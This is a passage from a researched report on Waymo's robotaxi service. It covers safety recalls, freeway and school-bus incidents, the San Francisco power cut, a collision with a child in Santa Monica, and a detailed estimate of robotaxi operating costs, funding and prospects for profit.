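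| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | New software and better information on closures |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering and staying in closed freeway lanes | Freeway driving stopped, final remedy still in development |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Poor response to hand signals at intersections | New software |

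Waymo's recalls have become more frequent over time, but not clearly more frequent per mile driven. It filed two in roughly its first 50 million driverless miles (one per 25 million), two over the 120 million or so it drove in 2025 (one per 60 million), and four over about 180 million so far in 2026 (one per 45 million). As with Zoox, the number of recalls is only a rough measure of safety.

The first recall followed two crashes in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards, angled across two lanes. The software misjudged where the pickup was going, and a Waymo car hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo's cars run the same software, so they can repeat an unusual mistake that two human drivers would be unlikely to make within minutes of each other.

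Waymo's cars hit barriers such as gates and chains 16 times between 2022 and 2024, without injuring anyone. Thin objects are hard for sensors to detect, but NHTSA was concerned that the cars had hit objects a competent driver would have avoided.

The flood case was a failure of decision-making. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. That day, Waymo stopped its cars from using faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This made the cars safer by shrinking their operational design domain, but did not improve their ability to handle floods.

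One of the November recalls followed a collision. A Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November, two weeks before it filed the recall.

### Closed freeway lanes

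Waymo's fix for cars entering closed parts of freeways did not work. In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. But on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

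NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes for cars entering freeway construction zones. Some cars failed to recognise the zone, and some gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo's new software improved recognition, gave construction zones higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a zone. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

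*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo says none caused a collision or an injury. That made 11 incidents after the June remedy, compared with 13 before it. Waymo's fleet was larger by the autumn, so the rate per mile may have fallen, but the remedy left much of the problem in place.

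At least 18 of the 24 incidents happened on four days, in groups of three to seven cars. Shared software again explains the pattern, because if one Waymo mishandles a closure, the next one to arrive probably will too. A fleet's incidents therefore can't be treated as independent events, which the arithmetic for rare faults requires. One badly marked closure can produce several incidents in a night after weeks without any.

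The last of these groups came two days before California's freeway ban took effect. The DMV said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the new incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo is working with the DMV to resume freeway driving.

### The San Francisco power cut

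On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, roughly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they passed through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars did this at once that the requests backed up, and cars waited in the road, some in intersections. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

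Waymo added the confirmation step as a precaution when its fleet was small. About 70 assistants are now on duty for some 3,000 cars, so the system depends on the cars needing help at different times. During a power cut, many need it at once. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections with less checking. This reduces the number of stalled cars but gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake.

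### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. According to the NTSB, the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before its front right corner hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and then directed the car to the side of the road. The assistant in the Austin case also worked in Novi.

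Waymo said the child had "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind an SUV, School Bus Fleet reported. The company said its car had slowed to under 6 mph by the time it hit her and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

The claim is plausible. If both brake equally hard, the software would need to start braking about a third of a second sooner than an alert person. But Waymo's model used the same starting speed for the human driver, and critics replied that a careful driver would have gone more slowly past double-parked cars outside a school. That could have made a large difference. By the same calculation as for the Uber crash, braking reduced the square of the car's speed by at least 17² − 6², or 253. The square of 15 is 225, so a car travelling at 15 mph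 that began braking at the same point would have stopped just before it reached her.

Waymo's comparison therefore shows that its software reacts quickly, but not whether the car should have been going 17 mph. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the time and place, and the NTSB has its own inquiry. Neither agency has published a conclusion.

### When Waymo stopped its cars and when it refused

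The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school until it could show that its cars would obey the law. Accounts differ on whether the request covered the whole city or only the streets around schools. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company thought its update was sufficient and had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. In its recall notice to NHTSA, Waymo said it had reviewed how often human drivers pass buses illegally, but it gave no figures for them or for its own cars.

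Waymo has restricted its cars quickly in other cases. It limited driving on flood-prone roads on the day of the April incident, and stopped freeway driving the day after seven cars entered a construction zone in May. When California banned it from freeways, it paused freeway driving in other states too. It has also been more open with regulators than Cruise, which left the dragging out of its crash report. Waymo found an unticketed school-bus pass through its own monitoring and reported it to NHTSA.

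The request in Austin would have limited Waymo's service more than those restrictions did. School buses stop on streets all over a city, so avoiding the roads beside schools would not have been enough. A citywide halt would have taken the cars off the road for part of the morning and afternoon on every school day. Waymo had reason to hope it could avoid this because it had found the fault and replaced the software.

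But when Waymo refused a temporary halt in early December, its fully updated fleet had been driving for less than three weeks, and the company had already given the district one assurance too early. A halt would have given it time to test the update around buses without putting children at risk. Its cars passed at least three more Austin buses by the end of March. The district could do little because Texas leaves regulating driverless cars to the state.

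## What it costs to run a robotaxi service

None of the four programmes has reported a profit. A robotaxi company doesn't pay a driver, but it must buy, clean, charge and insure the car and send someone when it gets stuck. An Uber driver does or pays for most of that. No company publishes its cost per mile, so the estimates below combine published figures with labelled assumptions.

### The costs that replace the driver

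The car is the easiest cost to estimate. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 3,000 cars driving just over four million miles a week, or about 190 miles a day each. If a finished Jaguar costs $125,000, the middle of the outside estimates, and lasts an assumed 300,000 miles, or a little over four years at that rate, the car costs about 42 cents a mile.

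Depot costs are harder to estimate. Uber is responsible for the depots in Austin and Atlanta, and elsewhere Waymo pays partner companies to do much of the work. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, told Senator Markey in a letter of 17 February 2026 that Waymo creates hundreds of jobs in each city, for workers such as mechanics, electricians, cleaners and security guards, but he gave no costs. The worked example assumes 35 cents a mile for cleaning, repairs, rent and depot staff, or about $67 per car per day. Electricity adds about 13 cents a mile if the car and its computers use half a kilowatt-hour per mile at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour.

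More is known about remote assistance, because senators asked about it. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo disclosed that some of its assistants work in the Philippines. According to McNamara's letter, about 70 assistants are on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities. Only American staff handle collisions, police and towing. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that, of seven companies, only Waymo used assistants overseas, and criticised it for accepting Philippine driving licences. Aurora, for example, keeps its assistants in Texas and Pennsylvania (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

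Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. At an assumed average of $25 an hour, including overheads, they cost about $294,000 a week, or 7 cents for each of the four million miles. If the average speed was 15 mph, human drivers would have needed about 267,000 hours to cover those miles, so Waymo needs about one hour of remote assistance for every 23 hours of driving. Even if the true hourly cost is double the assumed $25, remote staff are a small part of the total cost.

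No total cost for roadside recovery has been published. McNamara wrote that Waymo has a tool that lets an assistant prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but that nobody had used it outside training. In most cases someone has to go to the car. The known prices are for the smallest jobs, such as the roughly $11 Waymo was offering DoorDash couriers in Atlanta in early 2026 to shut a door that a passenger had left open. In the example, the 35 cents for depots includes recovery.

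Insurance should cost less for a robotaxi than for a car with a human driver, because Waymo's cars cause so few claims. Assuming $6,500 per property claim and $26,500 per injury claim, which are close to national averages, insurers would pay about 4.7 cents a mile for human drivers and less than half a cent for Waymo at the claim rates in the Swiss Re study.

The saving on ordinary claims is therefore only about 4 cents a mile, and one terrible crash can wipe it out for a small fleet. Cruise's settlement of $8–12 million with the woman its car dragged comes to about $2 for every mile Cruise had driven without a driver. Spread over the 200 million miles Waymo now drives in a year, it would come to about 5 cents a mile. The example assumes 10 cents a mile for insurance.

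Mapping costs depend on the size of the city rather than the number of miles driven there, so small fleets pay more per mile. If keeping a city's maps current and employing its local engineers cost $5 million a year, that would come to about 6 cents a mile for Waymo's 1,200 or so cars in the Bay Area and $1.43 a mile for its 50 or so in Orlando.

Research costs far more than all of these. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, had an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter. If it accounted for only 25% of the loss, it would be losing about $10 a mile.

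### Empty miles

In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California. Hubbard found that they had no rider for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Rides averaged 4.25 miles, and for each ride the fleet drove about 3.9 more miles empty.

Human drivers have the same problem on a slightly smaller scale. California's Air Resources Board found that 38.5% of the miles driven for Uber, Lyft and similar services in 2018 carried no passenger. But Uber and Lyft mostly pay their drivers by the trip, so the drivers bear much of the cost of their empty miles, while Waymo bears the full cost of its own.

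The share rose because Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles than in the previous quarter but gave 3% fewer rides. About 85% of the extra miles were empty. The state's data do not show why, but Hubbard suggests three reasons that could all apply: the fleet grew faster than demand, cars were preparing new territory, and the service was still recovering from the freeway pause.

The first reason fits best. Miles driven with no ride assigned rose 50%, as they would if more cars were driving around waiting for ride requests in July and August, when ridership was weak. Preparing new areas probably contributed, because the state approved Waymo's expansion in mid-August. The freeway pause is a weaker explanation because it covered about six weeks of the second quarter and about four of the third, so it should have affected both.

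If the main cause was weak summer demand, the share should already have improved in September, when ridership recovered. If the main cause was that the fleet grew faster than demand, the problem could last, since Waymo plans to double its fleet and then more than double it again.

Robotaxis also need remote staff when they drive without passengers. Hubbard calculates that Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote help at the same rate per mile in both quarters, so help rose with mileage even though rides fell. McNamara told Markey that software improvements had greatly reduced requests per mile over time. Both can be true, because McNamara was describing a longer period and counting every request, including the majority that the car resolves before an assistant answers.

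### A worked example

If each mile driven costs c, and a car carries passengers for a share s of its miles, each paid mile costs c/s. At s = 0.5, for instance, each paid mile costs 2c, because the car drives one empty mile for every paid one. The table adds up the parts of c for a Waymo car in a large, established city, leaving out research, head office and interest.

| Cost | Basis | Cents per mile driven |
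|---|---|---|
| Car and sensors | $125,000 (middle of outside estimates) over an assumed 300,000 miles | 42 |
| Cleaning, repairs, depots, recovery | Assumed | 35 |
| Electricity | Assumed | 13 |
| Insurance | Assumed, allowing for rare large claims | 10 |
| Remote assistance | 70 on duty (Waymo), assumed $25 an hour | 7 |
| Card fees | Assumed 3% of a $20 fare | 7 |
| Mapping and local engineers | Assumed $5 million a year in a city with 1,200 cars | 6 |
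| Total | | 120 |

If a robotaxi costs $1.20 per mile to run (c) and 52.1% of its miles are paid (s), each paid mile costs $2.30. The average California ride of 4.25 miles then breaks even at a fare of $9.79. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, so the next table varies them.

| Case | c | s | Cost per paid mile | Break-even fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | $1.20 | 52.1% | $2.30 | $9.79 |
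| Same costs, with the second quarter's empty share | $1.20 | 58.9% | $2.04 | $8.66 |
| $60,000 car, fewer empty miles | $0.98 | 60% | $1.63 | $6.94 |
| $150,000 car lasting 200,000 miles, dearer depots (60 cents) and insurance (15 cents) | $1.83 | 52.1% | $3.51 | $14.93 |

The rise in empty miles between the two quarters added $1.13 to the cost of each ride. A car costing half as much would save $1.70 per ride.

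The best fare comparison comes from Obi, an app that compares ride prices. It found that in the Bay Area in December 2025, Waymo's average quoted price was about $19.69, compared with $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft. These prices are only roughly comparable to the break-even fares, because they are quotes and the trips may have been longer or shorter than 4.25 miles.

If an Uber driver receives 65% of the fare, the driver gets $11.36. Based on the state's figure for empty miles, the driver covers about 6.9 miles to deliver a 4.25-mile ride. If the car and its fuel cost 40 cents a mile, about $8.60 is left to pay for the driver's work.

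Uber pays for insurance and card fees out of its own share, so a fair comparison removes them from Waymo's costs. That leaves $8.40 a ride, compared with $11.36 for the driver. On these assumptions, replacing the driver saves about $3 of the $8.60 labour cost of a ride, because the rest goes on a more expensive car, depot staff and extra empty miles. In the most expensive case, replacing the driver adds about $2 a ride.

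The margin is larger at Waymo's own fare of $19.69, where a ride in the central case earns about $9.90 more than it costs to provide. Waymo may therefore already make money on each ride in its busiest cities, before counting the costs shared across rides.

### Who pays until it breaks even

Alphabet has paid for most of Waymo, with growing help from outside investors.

| Date | Raised | Valuation | Main backers |
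|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About $3 billion | Not announced | Alphabet, Silver Lake and others |
| June 2021 | $2.5 billion | Not announced | Alphabet and existing investors |
| October 2024 | $5.6 billion | $45 billion | Alphabet and others |
| February 2026 | $16 billion | $126 billion | Alphabet, Dragoneer, DST Global, Sequoia |
| October 2026 | $5 billion loan | None | Pimco, Blackstone, Sixth Street |

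The four equity rounds total about $27 billion. Fintool's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion at $126 Billion Valuation* (2026) gives the figures for the 2024 round, and Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) lists the backers of the 2026 round.

Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reported that Alphabet was to put in $13 billion of the February round. That leaves about $3 billion from everyone else, which buys only about 2.4% of the company at Waymo's $126 billion valuation. Because outsiders bought such a small stake at that price, the valuation would be a poor guide to what Alphabet could get for the whole company.

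The October loan was Waymo's first borrowing. Waymo first sought $2–3 billion, and a source told Octus that even this would be among the largest such loans ever to a company with negative EBITDA, one that loses money even before interest, tax and the wear on its assets. Lenders offered enough for Waymo to raise the total to $5 billion. *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they charged 5.25 percentage points over the benchmark rate.

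That margin alone comes to about $260 million a year. Waymo provides about 26 million rides a year at its present rate, so even if each one earned the central estimate of $9.90, the margin would use up all the earnings. The loan makes sense only if Waymo grows. The 16,000 extra cars in the plan DiMauro reported would cost about $2 billion at $125,000 each, which leaves money for depots and new cities.

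Alphabet's published losses give only a rough idea of Waymo's losses. Its filing for the second quarter of 2026 describes Other Bets, the segment that includes Waymo, as several businesses combined, with revenue mainly from self-driving rides and internet services (Alphabet, 2026). The segment's loss overstates Waymo's because it includes the other businesses. But it may also leave out some of Waymo's costs, because Alphabet does not charge its segments for some of the shared research behind its general AI models, and Waymo uses the Gemini models.

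Other Bets, the Alphabet segment that includes Waymo, lost $1.43 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $3.62 billion in the fourth. Alphabet (2026) attributed $2.1 billion of the fourth-quarter costs to a pay charge at Waymo. It also confirmed that it had funded the "significant majority" of Waymo's $16 billion round. FutureSearch's *What will Alphabet report as Other Bets segment operating loss* (2026) lists losses of $2.1 billion and $1.8 billion for the next two quarters, and forecasts a loss of $8.1 billion for 2026.

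In the year to September 2026, Other Bets lost about $9.6 billion, or $7.5 billion without the pay charge. Cruise lost about $10.9 billion in nine years.

Waymo does not publish its revenue, average fare or cost per mile, or its profit or loss in any city. Electrek (2026) noted that Waymo gave no revenue figure when it announced its valuation. At about $20 a ride, half a million rides a week would bring in roughly $130 million a quarter, about a third of what Other Bets reported for the third quarter of 2026. Other Bets' revenue rose only 8% from a year earlier, although Waymo's rides in California rose by 53%, so the segment's other businesses probably shrank.

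Alphabet can afford the losses. Its operating income in that quarter was $40.6 billion after deducting them, and it spent $51.4 billion on buildings and equipment, mostly for AI. But Hong points out that its shares had just lost $482 billion in value in one day, and that investors were unhappy about its spending. Analysts blamed the fall on Google's search business, not on Waymo. Under pressure to spend less, Alphabet could still decide that Waymo should get more of its money elsewhere.

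### Why Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI

Argo AI is an example of what can happen when parent companies decide not to wait. Bryan Salesky, who had worked on Google's cars, and Peter Rander, who had worked on Uber's, founded it in Pittsburgh in 2016. In 2017, Ford promised it $1 billion. Volkswagen joined in 2020, contributing $1 billion in cash and its Munich self-driving unit, which the companies valued at $1.6 billion.

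By 2022 Argo had about 2,000 employees and was testing in cities in the United States and Germany. In May it began running cars without safety drivers in Miami and Austin, carrying only its own staff. Lyft customers could ride in its supervised cars. No serious crash or regulator had stopped the company, but on 26 October Ford and Volkswagen announced that they were closing it.

Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, which turned its quarterly result into a net loss of $827 million. Ford said Argo had failed to attract new investors. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said that profitable self-driving cars at scale were "a long way off" and that Ford would not necessarily have to develop the technology itself. Ford moved its spending, and some of Argo's engineers, to driver-assistance systems for the cars it sells. Volkswagen wrote down about €1.9 billion and said it would concentrate on other partnerships,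 including its work with Bosch.

Ford's reasons for ending its robotaxi programme were mainly time and money. It had promised a self-driving car for ride-hailing by 2021, but in 2022 it still expected years of further losses, and it could earn a return on driver assistance sooner. GM gave much the same explanation when it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, though it also had a crash to deal with. Ford had no such crash, so a robotaxi programme can close because of cost alone.

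Argo's closure doesn't prove that the technology had failed. A small number of its cars were driving without a supervisor aboard, and Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone less than two years later. Farley has been right about profit so far. Four years later, Waymo, the largest American service, still depends on its parent and its lenders, and Other Bets now loses as much in about four months as Ford wrote off.

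### Whether a larger fleet would make a profit

A larger robotaxi fleet could be profitable because it spreads some costs over more cars. Waymo needs one driving system whether it has 4,000 cars or 100,000, and adding cars in a city lowers the cost per car of its maps and depots. Each car should also become cheaper. Waymo built its newest driving system to cost less, and Dina reports that the company has designed its own chip. Remote assistance is already a small cost. A robotaxi can also work nearly all day, and Waymo has been able to charge more than Uber.

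By a rough calculation, Waymo would need about 78,000 cars to cover its shared costs. This assumes that research, head office and other shared costs come to $5 billion a year, which is less than the Other Bets loss. At $9.90 a ride, covering them would take about 505 million rides a year, and each car now provides 125 rides a week. At that rate, the 20,000 cars planned for the end of 2027 would cover about a quarter of the $5 billion.

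The required number of rides is large but not absurd, since Uber's customers took more than 13 billion trips in 2025, counting deliveries. Waymo would also need fewer cars if it cut research as the software matured. Cutting research would be risky while the company is still fixing recurring faults and preparing to open abroad.

Waymo's cost per ride could rise and its fares could fall as it grows. Its first cars in a city serve the busiest streets at the busiest times, and later ones have to look for riders in quieter places. If the share of miles driven with passengers fell to 45%, the break-even fare would rise from $9.79 to $11.33. Waymo may also have to cut its prices to fill more cars. Matching Uber's price of $17.47 would reduce its earnings per ride to about $7.70 and raise the fleet it needs to about 100,000 cars.

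Competitors could push fares lower than that. In Obi's survey, Tesla charged an average of about $8 in the Bay Area, less than Waymo's central break-even fare, although Tesla had a person supervising every car there and was probably losing money on each ride. Human drivers may become cheaper too. Gridwise, a company that tracks gig work, found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived (Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*). Their earnings could have fallen because they worked fewer hours, with no drop in hourly pay. But if drivers accept less per trip because they get fewer trips, Uber can lower its fares, and removing the driver saves less.

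The profit also has to pay for replacement cars. At the assumed life of 300,000 miles, Waymo would have to replace a fleet of 78,000 in a little over four years, at a cost of more than $2 billion a year. The break-even fares already include this, but Waymo has to pay for each car before it carries anyone. If demand is lower than expected or a regulator bars its cars from freeways, Waymo still owes its lenders, whereas an Uber driver who finds no passengers can stop work.
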